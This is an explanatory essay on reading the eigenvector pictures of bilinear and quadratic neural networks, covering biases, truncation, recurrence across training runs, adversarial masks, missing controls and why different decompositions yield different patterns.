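The four-pixel pattern v = (½, ½, −½, −½) shows what this does to the colours.

| Image | v·x | No bias | b = ½ | b = 1 |
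|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2¼ | 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 | ¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | ¼ | 1 |

With a bias of ½, an image that matches the red pixels scores no more than an evenly bright one, and with a bias of 1 it scores less. Reversing the pattern now changes the function unless b changes sign too. It makes sense to draw the pattern with b positive, so that matching the blue pixels counts for more than matching the red ones.

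With b = 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, v·x + b is never negative. Brightening a red pixel therefore never raises the term, so a reader may treat red as evidence against whatever the term supports, as in a linear classifier. The bias also allows stronger red weights to reject a rival class. With the pattern (½, ½, −1, −1) and a bias of 1, the image (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 4 and the image (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. Without the bias, both would score 1.

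An output with many eigenvectors can often take the same form. Completing the square gives

xᵀQx + fᵀx + c = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x + bᵢ)² + constant, with bᵢ = (vᵢ·f)/(2λᵢ)

Each eigenvector keeps its picture and gets its own offset. This works only if f has no component along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero. In x₁² + 2x₂, f has such a component, so the linear part has to stay separate. The picture of the linear part is f, and its colours have a fixed meaning because the linear part isn't squared. Blue pixels raise the output and red pixels lower it.

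Appending a fixed 1 to the input, the method that Pearce and colleagues describe, also gives an exact decomposition, but with different pictures. For the same function, one such decomposition is

x₁² + 2x₂ = x₁² + ½(x₂ + 1)² − ½(x₂ − 1)²

The second pixel now appears in both a positive and a negative eigenvector, although the function contains no x₂² term. The x₂² terms from the two eigenvectors cancel, leaving only the linear part. In a network with biases, it therefore helps to check the extra entry of each eigenvector, the one that multiplies the fixed 1, before interpreting such a pair as two opposing features. The image parts of these eigenvectors also need not be at right angles, because only the full vectors, which include the extra entry, are.

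None of this applies to the main digit and clothing classifiers, which have no biases. Pearce and colleagues report that networks with biases often fail to use them and rely on quadratic approximations instead. Their classifier for a single handwritten 1 and its negative was an exception and benefited greatly from biases. Preprocessing can also introduce a linear term. If a program subtracts an average image m from each image p, then (v·(p − m))² equals (v·p − v·m)², which has an offset of −v·m in terms of the original pixels.

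### Reading the later eigenvectors

Berkes and Wiskott could interpret the first two and last two eigenvectors of Units 4 and 28, but found the others difficult to interpret directly. The eigenvalues of these other eigenvectors are too large to ignore, since the third positive eigenvalue of Unit 4 is 4.72, more than two-thirds of the first.

They suggest reading the later eigenvectors as changes to the optimal stimulus rather than as pictures of separate features. Suppose there is no linear or constant term, and one turns the optimal stimulus by an angle α towards the eigenvector vᵢ without changing its norm. The output, as a share of its maximum, is then

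cos²α + (μᵢ/μ₁) sin²α

The closer μᵢ is to μ₁, the less the output falls. Berkes and Wiskott call the directions in which it falls least invariances, though it usually still falls a little. They made short animations that follow each direction until the output drops below 80 per cent of its maximum. In some, the stripes change position, width, orientation or curvature. For a change of orientation in Unit 4, the output crossed 80 per cent at 55 degrees. The formula gives 58 degrees for the third eigenvector and 56 for the fourth, so one of these may be the direction that rotates the stripes.

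A vector that looks shapeless on its own can have a clear effect when added to the optimal stimulus. Berkes and Wiskott illustrate this with a vector that bends the stripes into a curve. They criticise two studies from 2003 for treating eigenvectors as "relevant features" and discarding the unstructured ones. In one of these studies, Hashimoto thought a third eigenvector with slightly tilted stripes made a unit hard to interpret. Berkes and Wiskott suggest it may just mean that the unit tolerates small rotations.

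Pearce and colleagues read each digit pattern as a separate detector. The later eigenvectors can also be read as variations on the optimal stimulus, which is natural if real images lie near that stimulus. Both readings describe the same terms of the same sum, and the choice between them depends on the inputs. The top and bottom strokes of a 5 are easier to understand as separate parts, because the digit contains both.

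### Unusual optima and chance invariances

An optimal stimulus may also be unlike anything the function normally receives. The calculation doesn't account for how often different inputs of the same norm occur, and natural images contain far more coarse shading than fine detail. Berkes and Wiskott suggest checking whether the output at the optimal stimulus is far outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. If it is, other kinds of input may account for most of the function's activity and describe the function better.

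The optimal pattern also depends on the constraint. With a fixed norm, a grating must become fainter as it covers more of the patch, but with a fixed contrast it can spread without fading. In the 2005 study, Berkes and Wiskott found units that responded to corners and T-shapes with more than 80 per cent of their maximum output. An experimenter who fixed the contrast might call these shapes optimal, because a T has a larger norm than a bar of the same length and contrast.

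Claims of invariance need a comparison with chance. If the input has 50 dimensions and its norm is fixed, it can move in 49 independent directions. At a typical input, 48 of these leave the output unchanged to first order, whatever the function has learned. It is therefore only weak evidence of learned rotation invariance if a small rotation of some image barely changes the output. At the optimal stimulus, the first-order change is zero in every direction, so Berkes and Wiskott compare the second derivatives there, which measure how sharply the output falls.

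For the comparison, they generated random quadratic functions whose outputs on the image data had the same mean and variance as the learned units' outputs. For each function, they computed the optimal stimulus and kept one randomly chosen second derivative. Repeating this 50,000 times gave the distribution expected by chance. They counted an invariance of a learned unit as significant if its second derivative was closer to zero than the 95 per cent limit of that distribution.

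By this standard, 28 per cent of the invariances were significant, compared with at most 5 per cent expected from random functions. The phase-shift invariance was significant in every unit, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three significant invariances. But most of the 49 directions in a typical unit were not significantly flatter than expected by chance, so an animation that seems to show a meaningful change is not enough to establish an invariance. Berkes and Wiskott also caution that the test can't establish the joint significance of several invariances, because the eigenvalues of a function depend on one another.

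Pearce and colleagues make a simpler comparison for the negation feature in their language model, plotting its eigenvalues against those of a random symmetric matrix whose entries have the same standard deviation. The two largest eigenvalues stand out from those of the random matrix, but the comparison does not take the inputs into account. For a digit classifier, one could follow Berkes and Wiskott more closely by drawing random quadratic functions with the same output mean and variance on the training images, and comparing their spectra and patterns with the learned ones.

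## Testing whether the patterns explain the network's decisions

A pattern that looks like a 3 suggests that the network recognises a 3 by that shape. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

1. The eigenvector terms add up to exactly the score the network gives.
2. A few of these terms are enough to settle which class scores highest.
3. Networks that start from different random weights learn the same patterns.
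4. When a person describes what a picture shows, the description correctly predicts what the network does.

Exactness follows from algebra and holds for every network of this kind, including one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a picture means anything. The other three premises need to be tested by experiment. The fourth premise matters most, because the others could all be true of patterns that nobody can describe, and it has the least evidence.

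### Keeping only the largest terms

Truncation tests whether a few eigenvectors per digit are enough to determine the network's answer. It involves keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues for each digit, computing the ten scores from them, and measuring accuracy. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues did this for a network with 300 eigenvectors per digit. When they kept ten per digit, counting those with positive and negative eigenvalues together, validation accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent. The drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more eigenvectors.

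In the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues repeated the test for six widths between 30 and 1,000, with five training runs each. Networks of different widths were about equally accurate when cut down to the same small number of eigenvectors. The researchers also write that keeping "only a handful of eigenvectors" lowers accuracy by 0.01 per cent, which would be one image out of the 10,000 in the MNIST test set. They don't say how many eigenvectors they kept or how wide the network was, so the workshop result is easier to use.

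Ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits make 100 patterns. This is far fewer than 3,000, but ten times as many as in the galleries, which have one picture per class.

Accuracy is a loose measure of whether the truncated network makes the same decisions as the full one. If the full network gets 98 per cent of the images right and the truncated one 97 per cent, they could disagree on anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent of the images, because each may be wrong where the other is right. Counting how often the two networks give the same answer would be a stricter test.

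A truncated set of terms can also reproduce an answer while misstating how close the decision was. If the dropped terms add 0.3 to the winning score and 0.1 to the runner-up's, removing them narrows the gap by 0.2, often without changing the answer. In a close decision, the answer may well change. If the scores are 0.70 for a 5 and 0.66 for a 6, dropping terms that add 0.05 to the 5's score alone reverses the result. Most test digits are easy and dominate the average, but people tend to want explanations for the ambiguous ones.

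Test accuracy can also hide changes in how the network classifies unusual images. Dropping an eigenvector that responds mainly to border pixels would hardly affect test accuracy, but it could change the answer for an image with a mark on the border.

Keeping only the top eigenvectors shows that they are sufficient for most test images. They may not be necessary, because the other 290 per digit might classify many images correctly on their own. Removing the top ten and keeping the rest would test this, but Pearce and colleagues report only truncations that keep the top eigenvectors.

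### Recurrence across training runs

Pearce and colleagues measure how alike two patterns are by their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(g, h) = g·h / (|g||h|)

The cosine similarity of two patterns is 1 if they differ only in overall strength and 0 if they are at right angles. Because v and −v are the same detector, the comparison has to ignore sign, usually by taking the absolute value. Suppose five networks learn the same pattern, but the eigenvalue routine returns v for three of them and −v for the other two. Of the ten pairs, four have a similarity of 1 and six have a similarity of −1. The average is −0.2, but with absolute values it is 1, as it should be for identical patterns.

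The two papers pair the eigenvectors differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Networks compared | Pairing | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal widths (ICLR paper) | Same place in the ranking | 0.8 to 0.9 for the top eigenvector |
| Both of width 300 (workshop paper) | Best match among positive eigenvectors | About 0.9 for the top five or so |
| Widths 30 and 300 (workshop paper) | Best match among positive eigenvectors | 0.5 to 0.6 for the top eigenvectors |

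Pairing by rank is the stricter method. If two networks learn the same two patterns but rank them in opposite orders, pairing by rank gives a low similarity, while searching for the best match finds both patterns. The ICLR result therefore supports the stronger claim that the top eigenvectors recur in order as well as in content. Pearce and colleagues also found that wider networks generally agree more closely.

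These figures are far above chance. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels have an average absolute similarity of about 0.03, and the best match among 150 random candidates would reach only about 0.1. A fairer baseline would account for the patterns all coming from networks trained on centred digits and having most of their weight in the middle of the image. One such baseline would be the similarity between the top patterns of different digits.

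The square of the cosine gives the share of one pattern's squared length that lies along the other. This share is 81 per cent for a similarity of 0.9, but only 25 to 36 per cent for similarities of 0.5 to 0.6. Pearce and colleagues point out that patterns with moderate similarities can still look alike, and illustrate this with the digit 3. The same happens when a vertical stroke two pixels wide is moved one pixel to the right. Half of its pixels still overlap with the original, so the similarity is ½, but most people would describe the two pictures in the same words.

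Cosine similarity can also understate how closely two networks agree. Suppose two patterns each have a squared length of 100. Pixels that digits cover contribute 80, and the patterns are identical there. Pixels that are dark in every image contribute the other 20, and the weights there are left over from initialisation and unrelated between the two patterns. The similarity is about 0.8, but the two detectors return the same number for every digit in the dataset. Comparing the detectors' outputs on real images would avoid this problem but would require data.

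If a pattern recurs across networks, it isn't an accident of their random starting weights. Recurrence doesn't establish what the pattern means, though, because networks trained on the same images in the same way also share any quirks of the dataset. In the example of the pen stroke and the glare, every well-trained network would show the same misleading red pixel. Berkes and Wiskott's edge-like patterns also appeared with noise images that contained no objects, so finding them repeatedly with photographs would not have shown that they represent outlines.

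Single patterns may also be the wrong thing to compare. In their study of bilinear autoencoders for language models, Dooms and colleagues report that the input subspace their method recovers is stable even though the individual components differ. Similarly, two networks' top two eigenvectors for a digit could span the same plane but point in different directions within it. The patterns would look different when compared one by one, although they respond to the same part of the image.

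### A task with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which strokes a digit classifier should use, so a description of its patterns can't be checked against a known answer. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained a network on a task with a known rule, which is to answer "True" for images that resemble a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative.

The task comes from a public challenge that Stephen Casper set in February 2023. He trained a small convolutional network, which scans an image with the same filters at every position, on images labeled by a secret rule, and asked researchers to recover the rule from the network. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) describes the rule using the L1 distance between each image and a target image, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding pixels. Images at a small or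 large distance got one label, and images at a medium distance got the other.

Distance from an image may seem to have little to do with a dot product, but for a target t whose pixels are all 0 or 1 they are the same measurement. Where the target is dark, an image pixel p adds p to the distance. Where the target is bright, it adds 1 − p. The total is

distance = n − 2s, with s = p·(t − ½)

where n is the number of bright pixels in the target. A small distance means a large s and a large distance means a very negative s. Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels, so for them the relation is approximate.

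Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who solved the challenge, found this dot product by trial and error. Their rule in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges EIS VII* (2023) is that the answer is "False" if s lies between −17,305 and −7,762 (in their units of brightness) and "True" otherwise. The rule matches the network's answers on 96.2 per cent of the images.

The negative of the target, or its complement, is the image 1 − t, in which every pixel's brightness is subtracted from 1. If S is the sum of all the entries in a pattern g, then

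g·(1 − t) = S − g·t

When an eigenvector's entries sum to zero, its dot products with the target and the complement differ only in sign. Squaring removes the sign, so the eigenvector contributes the same amount for both images. When the sum isn't zero, the two contributions differ. For example, let the target have one bright pixel out of four, t = (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Pattern g | Sum | g·t | g·(1 − t) | Squares |
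|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼) | 0 | ¾ | −¾ | 9/16 and 9/16 |
| (½, −½, −½, −½) | −1 | ½ | −3/2 | ¼ and 9/4 |

With the second pattern, t − ½, the complement contributes nine times as much as the target. Adding an offset of −S/2 to the dot product before squaring makes the two contributions equal. In this example the offset is ½, so the dot products become 1 and −1.

A bias can supply this offset, and it also solves a second problem. The network answers "True" when the True output is higher than the False output, meaning their difference is positive. A positive eigenvector on its own never makes the difference negative, so without anything to oppose it the network would say "True" to nearly every image. The band rule shows what is missing. It is equivalent to

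(s + 17,305)(s + 7,762) > 0

because the two factors have opposite signs only when s is inside the band. This product is a single bilinear hidden unit, with two equal rows of weights and two different biases. Take the biases away and the unit computes s², which is never negative.

Pearce and colleagues also use the threshold to explain why biases help on this task. The learned bias contributes negatively, as expected if it sets a threshold that the positive eigenvector's contribution must exceed. Without biases, a network learns quadratic substitutes, which generalise badly. It could, for example, subtract a multiple of the image's squared length. This is nearly constant for digits with similar amounts of ink, but it sets the threshold too low for thin digits and too high for heavy ones.

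Pearce and colleagues report that, with biases, the leading eigenvector is enough to do the task. Two smaller eigenvectors seem to fit details of the training images, and one of these, which is negative, appears to penalise diagonal strokes. Both disappear when the researchers regularise the network more strongly. The picture thus recovers the target and its complement, and because the rule is known, the remaining patterns can be recognised as not part of it.

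This is the best evidence that a picture can reveal what a network computes, but the conditions were favourable. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to Casper's network, which has a different architecture, so they trained their own. They already knew the rule, which a single squared dot product can nearly express. Casper had set the challenge because he thought researchers too often choose convenient tasks. Pearce and colleagues describe the rule as high cosine similarity to the target or its complement. Unlike Casper's distance, cosine similarity ignores the overall brightness of the image, so their network may have learned a slightly different task.

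Pearce and colleagues argue that their method needs neither the training data nor a hint, both of which the earlier solution used. The hint in the challenge was the target image. Casper regrets giving it, because one person found the rule just by playing with the network. A blue 1 on a red background is a strong clue, but they do not report showing it to anyone who didn't already know the answer.

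Someone can describe a pattern correctly and still be wrong about which real images match it. The red part does detect negatives of a 1, but MNIST digits are mostly dark, so none of them looks like a negative. The closest matches are digits with a lot of ink away from the 1's stroke. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked up the most extreme example, they found a 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested their account more thoroughly than Pearce and colleagues tested theirs. They classed 48 of the 200 neurons in one layer as detectors of the target, 31 as detectors of the complement and 121 as useless, then switched off one group at a time. Switching off the complement detectors reduced performance on images close to the complement to chance, while switching off the target detectors hardly affected performance on those images. The reverse held for images close to the target.

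The first attempt to switch neurons off set their activity to zero, which turned almost every answer into "True" because the complement detectors normally have an effect below zero even when they detect nothing. Replacing each neuron's activity with its lowest value in the dataset gave the clean result. Truncating eigenvectors carries a similar risk. A positive term raises its class's score on nearly every image, so dropping it lowers that score and can change answers even if the term never helped to tell two classes apart. Replacing the term with its average over the training images would separate this general shift from the term's role in distinguishing classes.

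Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's last test was causal scrubbing, which replaces a neuron's activity on one image with its activity on another image that should, according to the explanation, have the same effect. If the explanation is right, the network's answers should not change. When they swapped all the neurons at once, 93 to 94 per cent of the answers stayed the same.

The same test would work for digit patterns. To check whether an eigenvector detects the top stroke of a 5, one could group images by their top stroke, swap the eigenvector's activation between images in the same group, and count how many of the network's answers change. The swaps should change few answers if the description is right, and more if the activation depends on other parts of the digit.

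### Masks that change the answer

According to Casper, one way to evaluate an interpretability tool is to use it to predict how a network will handle unusual inputs, then check whether the predictions are correct. Pearce and colleagues made such predictions with adversarial masks, which are fixed patterns added to any image to make the network mistake it for a chosen digit. They built the masks from the network's weights, without training the masks or running the network.

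Using one of the 3's own patterns as its mask would also activate overlapping eigenvectors that belong to other digits. To limit this, they took a set of top positive eigenvectors as the rows of a matrix and computed its pseudoinverse, which generalises the inverse to non-square matrices. This gives one mask mᵢ for each eigenvector, with a dot product of 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with every other one in the set.

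A three-pixel example shows what this does to the picture. Suppose that the detector for one digit is (1, 1, 0) and the detector for another is (0, 1, 1). The mask for the first is

m = (⅔, ⅓, −⅓)

The mask's dot product with the first detector is ⅔ + ⅓ = 1, and with the second it is ⅓ − ⅓ = 0. The mask brightens the shared middle pixel half as much as the first pixel, and it darkens the third, although the first detector gives that pixel no weight. With ten overlapping patterns instead of two, the mask can look nothing like the pattern it activates.

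Adding s times the mask to an image p changes the eigenvector's term from λ(g·p)² to

λ(g·p + s)²

A mask with s = 1 makes the term four times as large if g·p is 1, but reduces it to zero if g·p is −1. One mask therefore works on many images only if g·p has the same sign for all of them or s is large enough to outweigh the differences in g·p.

The main example in the ICLR paper is a mask for the digit 3, for a network trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15. The mask doesn't look like a 3, although the eigenvector it comes from does. Pearce and colleagues averaged the results over masks from the top three eigenvectors. These masks reduced accuracy significantly more than control masks with the same pixel values in random order, and they made the network misclassify more digits as 3s.

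The result shows that the eigenvectors causally affect the network's answers, but it is mixed evidence for reading them as pictures. A person who sees a 3 in the pattern would predict that adding a 3 to an image makes the network answer "3", but not that a mask without any visible 3 does so too. The successful prediction came from linear algebra, and it shows that the network can respond strongly to something very different from the shape in the picture. Pearce and colleagues relate this to a theory of Ilyas and co-authors (2019), who argued that adversarial examples exploit features that help predict the class but are easily disturbed by small changes to the image.

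The control masks also make the comparison easy. Shuffling a mask's pixels turns it into something like independent noise, which this network had learned to tolerate. A mask shifted a few pixels to one side, or one built for another digit, would still be smooth and would make the comparison harder.

A second mask comes closer to testing what a person sees. For a network trained without regularisation, Pearce and colleagues limited the mask to border pixels that are active in fewer than 1 per cent of the images, and it still changed the network's answers more than the controls did. The prediction of a weakness there came from the picture itself, which has coloured patches where they make no sense. They note that such a mask could be drawn by hand. The result supports reading the eigenvectors as images, although it confirms only a description of where the weights are, without reference to strokes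 or digits.

### Explaining single images

Pearce and colleagues also use the patterns to explain why the network gave a particular answer. They plot the sorted eigenvector activations for the highest-scoring digits alongside each digit's top patterns and the input image. They concede that this method is generally less human-friendly than others, but value it because it is based entirely on the network's weights.

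Of their two published cases, the badly drawn 5 that won on its negative terms shows how much an explanation can depend on the other classes. With invented numbers, the three leading scores might come about like this:

| Digit | Positive terms | Negative terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The 5 won because negative patterns lowered the scores for the 6 and the 8, so the row for the 5 doesn't explain the result. Someone who examined only the patterns for the 5 would see strokes that match the image and accept them as the reason, but the patterns for the 6 and the 8 also have strokes that match. Decomposing the matrix for 5 minus 6 would put the relevant differences between those two digits in one set of pictures.

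In the other case, the network took a 2 for a 7, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to the digit's flat top stroke and steep slanted stroke. This would be easy to test, because redrawing only the top stroke as a curve should then raise the score for a 2 relative to the score for a 7. Changing an unrelated part of the digit by the same amount should have less effect. Pearce and colleagues do not report any such edits.

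Two cases are too few to tell how often explanations of this kind are right. Both images are hard to classify, so their scores are probably close, and the many small terms that the plots leave out matter most in close decisions. To test whether an explanation covers the decision, one could add up the terms it mentions and compare the total with the gap between the two leading scores. If the terms add up to 0.1 and the gap is 0.5, the explanation leaves out most of the reason for the decision.

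### Controls that the papers lack

Neither paper by Pearce and colleagues reports a study in which people interpret the patterns without knowing which digit each one belongs to. The researchers chose, captioned and described the patterns themselves, and they knew the digits. Knowing the digit makes it easy to see the top of a 5 in a horizontal band that could as well be the top of a 7.

A blind study would be fairly easy to run. Participants would see a pattern and the sign of its eigenvalue, but not the digit, and choose which of two images activates the pattern more strongly. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. To test whether people understand the patterns or just match shapes, the study should include some pairs in which one image resembles the pattern but activates it weakly, such as an image that covers both the blue and the red parts.

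Studies of this kind exist for other methods. Casper describes one in which he and his colleagues planted 12 hidden flaws, called trojans, in networks that classify photographs. Each trojan makes the network give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears in the image. People looked at pictures from various interpretability tools and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. The best result was 49 per cent correct, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

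The papers also lack a control with randomised weights. Adebayo and co-authors popularised this test in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. When they replaced trained weights with random ones, some methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have explained what the network had learned.

Eigenvector pictures pass the simplest version of the test almost by definition, because they are computed only from the weights and become noise when every weight is random and independent. A more demanding version is to keep the trained embedding, randomise the bilinear layer and the classification head, and draw the pictures again. Every projected pattern is a weighted sum of the embedding's rows, so if training has made these rows smooth and stroke-like, even a random eigenvector gives a sum of strokes that an observer might see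 as part of a digit. Only what the real patterns show beyond these partly randomised ones is evidence about how the network combines strokes into a decision.

Another control would shuffle the labels before training but keep the architecture and images the same. The labels would then be unrelated to the shapes, so the network could learn only by memorising. Berkes and Wiskott's random quadratic functions serve a similar purpose for natural images, showing how much apparent structure arises without learning. If people described the patterns from shuffled labels as confidently as the published ones, their descriptions would reflect digits in general more than how the network tells them apart.

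## Why the same network can yield different patterns

A trained network gives each image one set of scores, but several sets of pictures can describe how it computes them. The most harmless difference between these sets is that blue and red are swapped, since v and −v are the same detector. In other cases the shapes also change, which changes a person's account of which strokes the network detects.

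### Nearly equal eigenvalues

Take an interaction matrix for two pixels that hardly interact:

Q = [[1.02, 0.01], [0.01, 1]]

The eigenvectors are about (0.92, 0.38) and (−0.38, 0.92), which lie 22.5 degrees from the pixel axes, so neither is a picture of a single pixel.

The angle follows from the definition of an eigenvector. Let v = (cos θ, sin θ) be an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, d). The matrix doesn't turn v, so Qv has no component along the perpendicular direction (−sin θ, cos θ). Multiplying this out gives

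b cos 2θ − ½(a − d) sin 2θ = 0, or tan 2θ = 2b/(a − d)

The rotation depends on the size of b relative to the gap a − d, however large a and d are. In the example, 2b and a − d are both 0.02, so 2θ is 45 degrees. The table gives the rotation for a narrow gap and for a gap ten times as wide.

| Off-diagonal entry | Diagonal 1.02 and 1 | Diagonal 1.2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.9° | 0.3° |
| 0.01 | 22.5° | 2.9° |
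| 0.1 | 42.1° | 22.5° |

With an off-diagonal entry of −0.01 instead of 0.01, the eigenvectors are rotated 22.5 degrees in the opposite direction. The two first patterns are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.71, but the two matrices' scores for an image of length one never differ by more than 0.02.

In the published digit spectra, the gap between the first two negative eigenvalues is 0.08 for the 4 but only 0.02 for the 5. An interaction of about 0.01 between the 5's two eigenvectors would turn them by 22.5 degrees, while the same rotation for the 4 would take about 0.04. The 4's first negative pattern, which seems to detect 9s, is therefore more trustworthy than the 5's. The network that Pearce and colleagues trained on shifted digits is even more sensitive to small changes in the weights because its leading eigenvalues are close together. Such changes could remix the copies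 of a stroke at different positions.

Such a rotation leaves the plane of the two eigenvectors unchanged. For any image x, the sum (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² is the same for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors in that plane. If both eigenvalues are close to λ, the two terms together contribute about λ times this sum, whichever pair the computer returns.

### Other exact sums of squares

Different pictures are possible even when the eigenvalues are far apart. Berkes and Wiskott show this by building the length of each pattern into its picture. Let aᵢ = √|λᵢ| vᵢ, and put these scaled patterns in the rows of two matrices, A₊ for the positive eigenvalues and A₋ for the negative ones. The quadratic part of the output is then a difference of two squared lengths:

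xᵀQx = |A₊x|² − |A₋x|²

Rotating or reflecting a vector doesn't change its length. Replacing A₊ with R₊A₊ and A₋ with R₋A₋, where R₊ and R₋ are any rotations or reflections, therefore leaves the output the same for every image. The rows of the new matrices are mixtures of the old patterns.

For example, the score 4x₁² + x₂² has the scaled patterns (2, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives

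4x₁² + x₂² = ½(2x₁ + x₂)² + ½(2x₁ − x₂)²

Each eigenvector shows one pixel. The two new patterns each show both pixels, in the same colour in one pattern and in different colours in the other, and the patterns are not at right angles to each other.

Berkes and Wiskott applied random rotations of this kind to Unit 4, the function that responds to stripes of one orientation. The resulting images have less structure than the eigenvectors, although the orientation and width of the stripes are still recognisable. The weights of the terms also become more equal. The four largest weights are 3.28, 3.27, 2.36 and 2.32 for the eigenvectors (half the eigenvalues), and 1.46, 1.40, 1.22 and 1.22 for one of the rotated sets.

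They write as if these rotations were the only freedom, but positive terms can also mix with negative ones. For example,

x₁² − x₂² = (1¼x₁ + ¾x₂)² − (¾x₁ + 1¼x₂)²

The eigenvectors on the left are two separate pixels. The two patterns on the right have a cosine similarity of 0.88, so they look nearly the same, although one is a positive term and the other a negative one. This kind of mixing is also why projecting eigenvectors to pixels and decomposing the pixel matrix can give different images for the same score.

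In a network of width 300, the interaction matrix has 45,150 distinct entries, but a set of 300 scaled patterns with 300 entries each contains 90,000 numbers. The matrix therefore leaves 44,850 numbers undetermined. Requiring every pair of patterns to be at right angles adds one condition per pair, and 300 patterns form 44,850 pairs, so there are exactly enough conditions to fix the undetermined numbers.

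### Right angles as a choice

Suppose Q = Σᵢ cᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ, where the patterns aᵢ have length one and are at right angles to one another. Multiplying Q by one pattern aⱼ removes every other term and leaves Qaⱼ = cⱼaⱼ, so each pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue cⱼ. If the eigenvalues are all different, no other set of patterns at right angles gives the same score.

Nothing in the network's scores requires right angles, however, and the features of a digit may well overlap. Suppose a network has two detectors for a horizontal stroke at neighbouring heights, and the detectors share a row of pixels. With one pixel standing for each row, they could be

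a = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and b = (0, 1, 1)/√2

and the score (a·x)² + (b·x)². The eigenvectors point along (1, 2, 1), with eigenvalue 1.5, and (1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. The first picture is a blurred stroke that covers both heights, and the second has blue at the top and red at the bottom. Neither shows one of the two detectors.

The right-angle condition alone produces the red in the second picture. Two patterns without red can be at right angles only if they have no coloured pixels in common, since every shared pixel adds a positive amount to their dot product. If the first pattern of a pixel matrix is blue everywhere, all the later ones must contain both colours. The same effect could have contributed to the striped patterns for the top of the 5, although projected patterns don't satisfy the condition exactly.

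Pearce and colleagues list orthogonality among the limitations of their method and expect it to hamper interpretation mainly when many eigenvalues are large. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) go further and do not try to recover individual patterns. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, they train one network to imitate another whose output is the average of the squared dot products of its weight vectors wᵢ with the input. Rotating these vectors among themselves leaves the output unchanged, so the researchers try to recover only the matrix Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ, up to a constant factor.

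Watching the network learn doesn't remove this ambiguity either. *Spectral Indistinguishability and Learning-Curve Identifiability in Quadratic Networks* (Yang, 2026) analyses idealised training on unlimited data, in which the change in the matrix at each moment depends only on the matrix itself. Two networks whose units differ by a rotation start with the same matrix, so they compute the same function throughout training. Yang proves that, with Gaussian inputs and a known target that meets a technical condition, the exact curve of the training loss determines the starting matrix, apart from the signs of its coordinates. The curve can't determine the units, and even recovering the matrix was highly sensitive to small errors in Yang's numerical tests.

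### Products of two strokes

Some features are products of two different dot products instead of the square of one. For example, x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ measure two strokes, is large only when both strokes are present. Its eigenvectors lie along (1, 1), with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue −½. Neither eigenvector shows just one stroke, although the network measures each stroke separately.

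The same happens in any hidden unit that multiplies two detectors w and v of length one, because its eigenvectors are their sum and difference. To check this, let c be their cosine similarity, w·v. The interaction matrix of the product (w·x)(v·x) is Q = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), and

Q(w + v) = ½[w(c + 1) + v(1 + c)] = ½(c + 1)(w + v)

Q(w − v) = ½[w(c − 1) + v(1 − c)] = ½(c − 1)(w − v)

The balance between the two eigenvalues depends on how much the detectors overlap.

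| Cosine c | Eigenvalue of w + v | Eigenvalue of w − v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | ¾ | −¼ |
| 0 | ½ | −½ |
| −½ | ¼ | −¾ |

If w and v are neighbouring vertical bands, the network responds to brightness in both bands together, and the negative term, w − v, cancels the response to one band alone. The picture of w − v has a blue band beside a red one, so it looks just like the edge detectors in the clothing classifiers, even though the network isn't detecting an edge here. A viewer can avoid this misreading by checking the sign of the eigenvalue and looking for a positive eigenvector that shows the same areas in a single colour.

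For the overlapping strokes a and b, the sum (a·x)² + (b·x)² and the product (a·x)(b·x) have the same two eigenvectors, along (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5 for the sum, and 0.75 and −0.25 for the product. Only the minus sign shows that the network requires both strokes at once.

In their work on bilinear autoencoders, Dooms and colleagues describe the sum of two squared terms as a detector for both features, and the difference as a detector for the first without the second. Either description can mislead. A sum of squares is also large when one feature is very strong and the other is absent. The difference ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² could be described as "the first pattern without the second", but it equals x₁x₂, so "both pixels together" is a simpler description.

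With one positive and one negative eigenvalue, it is easy to recover the product. Since α² − β² = (α + β)(α − β), the two factors are

√λ₊ v₊ + √|λ₋| v₋ and √λ₊ v₊ − √|λ₋| v₋

where v₊ and v₋ are the two eigenvectors. A quadratic expression of this kind factors in only one way, apart from the order and scale of the factors. For x₁x₂, the formula returns (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The negation feature that Pearce and colleagues found in a language model may be an example of this. Its two main eigenvalues have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, so the two terms together equal the product of the input's components along two nearly perpendicular directions (cosine similarity about −0.03). This agrees with the interactions they list, in which features for negation words interact strongly with features for negative sentiment, but neither kind interacts much with itself.

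The trick stops working when a score contains several products, because these can mix too:

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = ½(x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄) + ½(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄)

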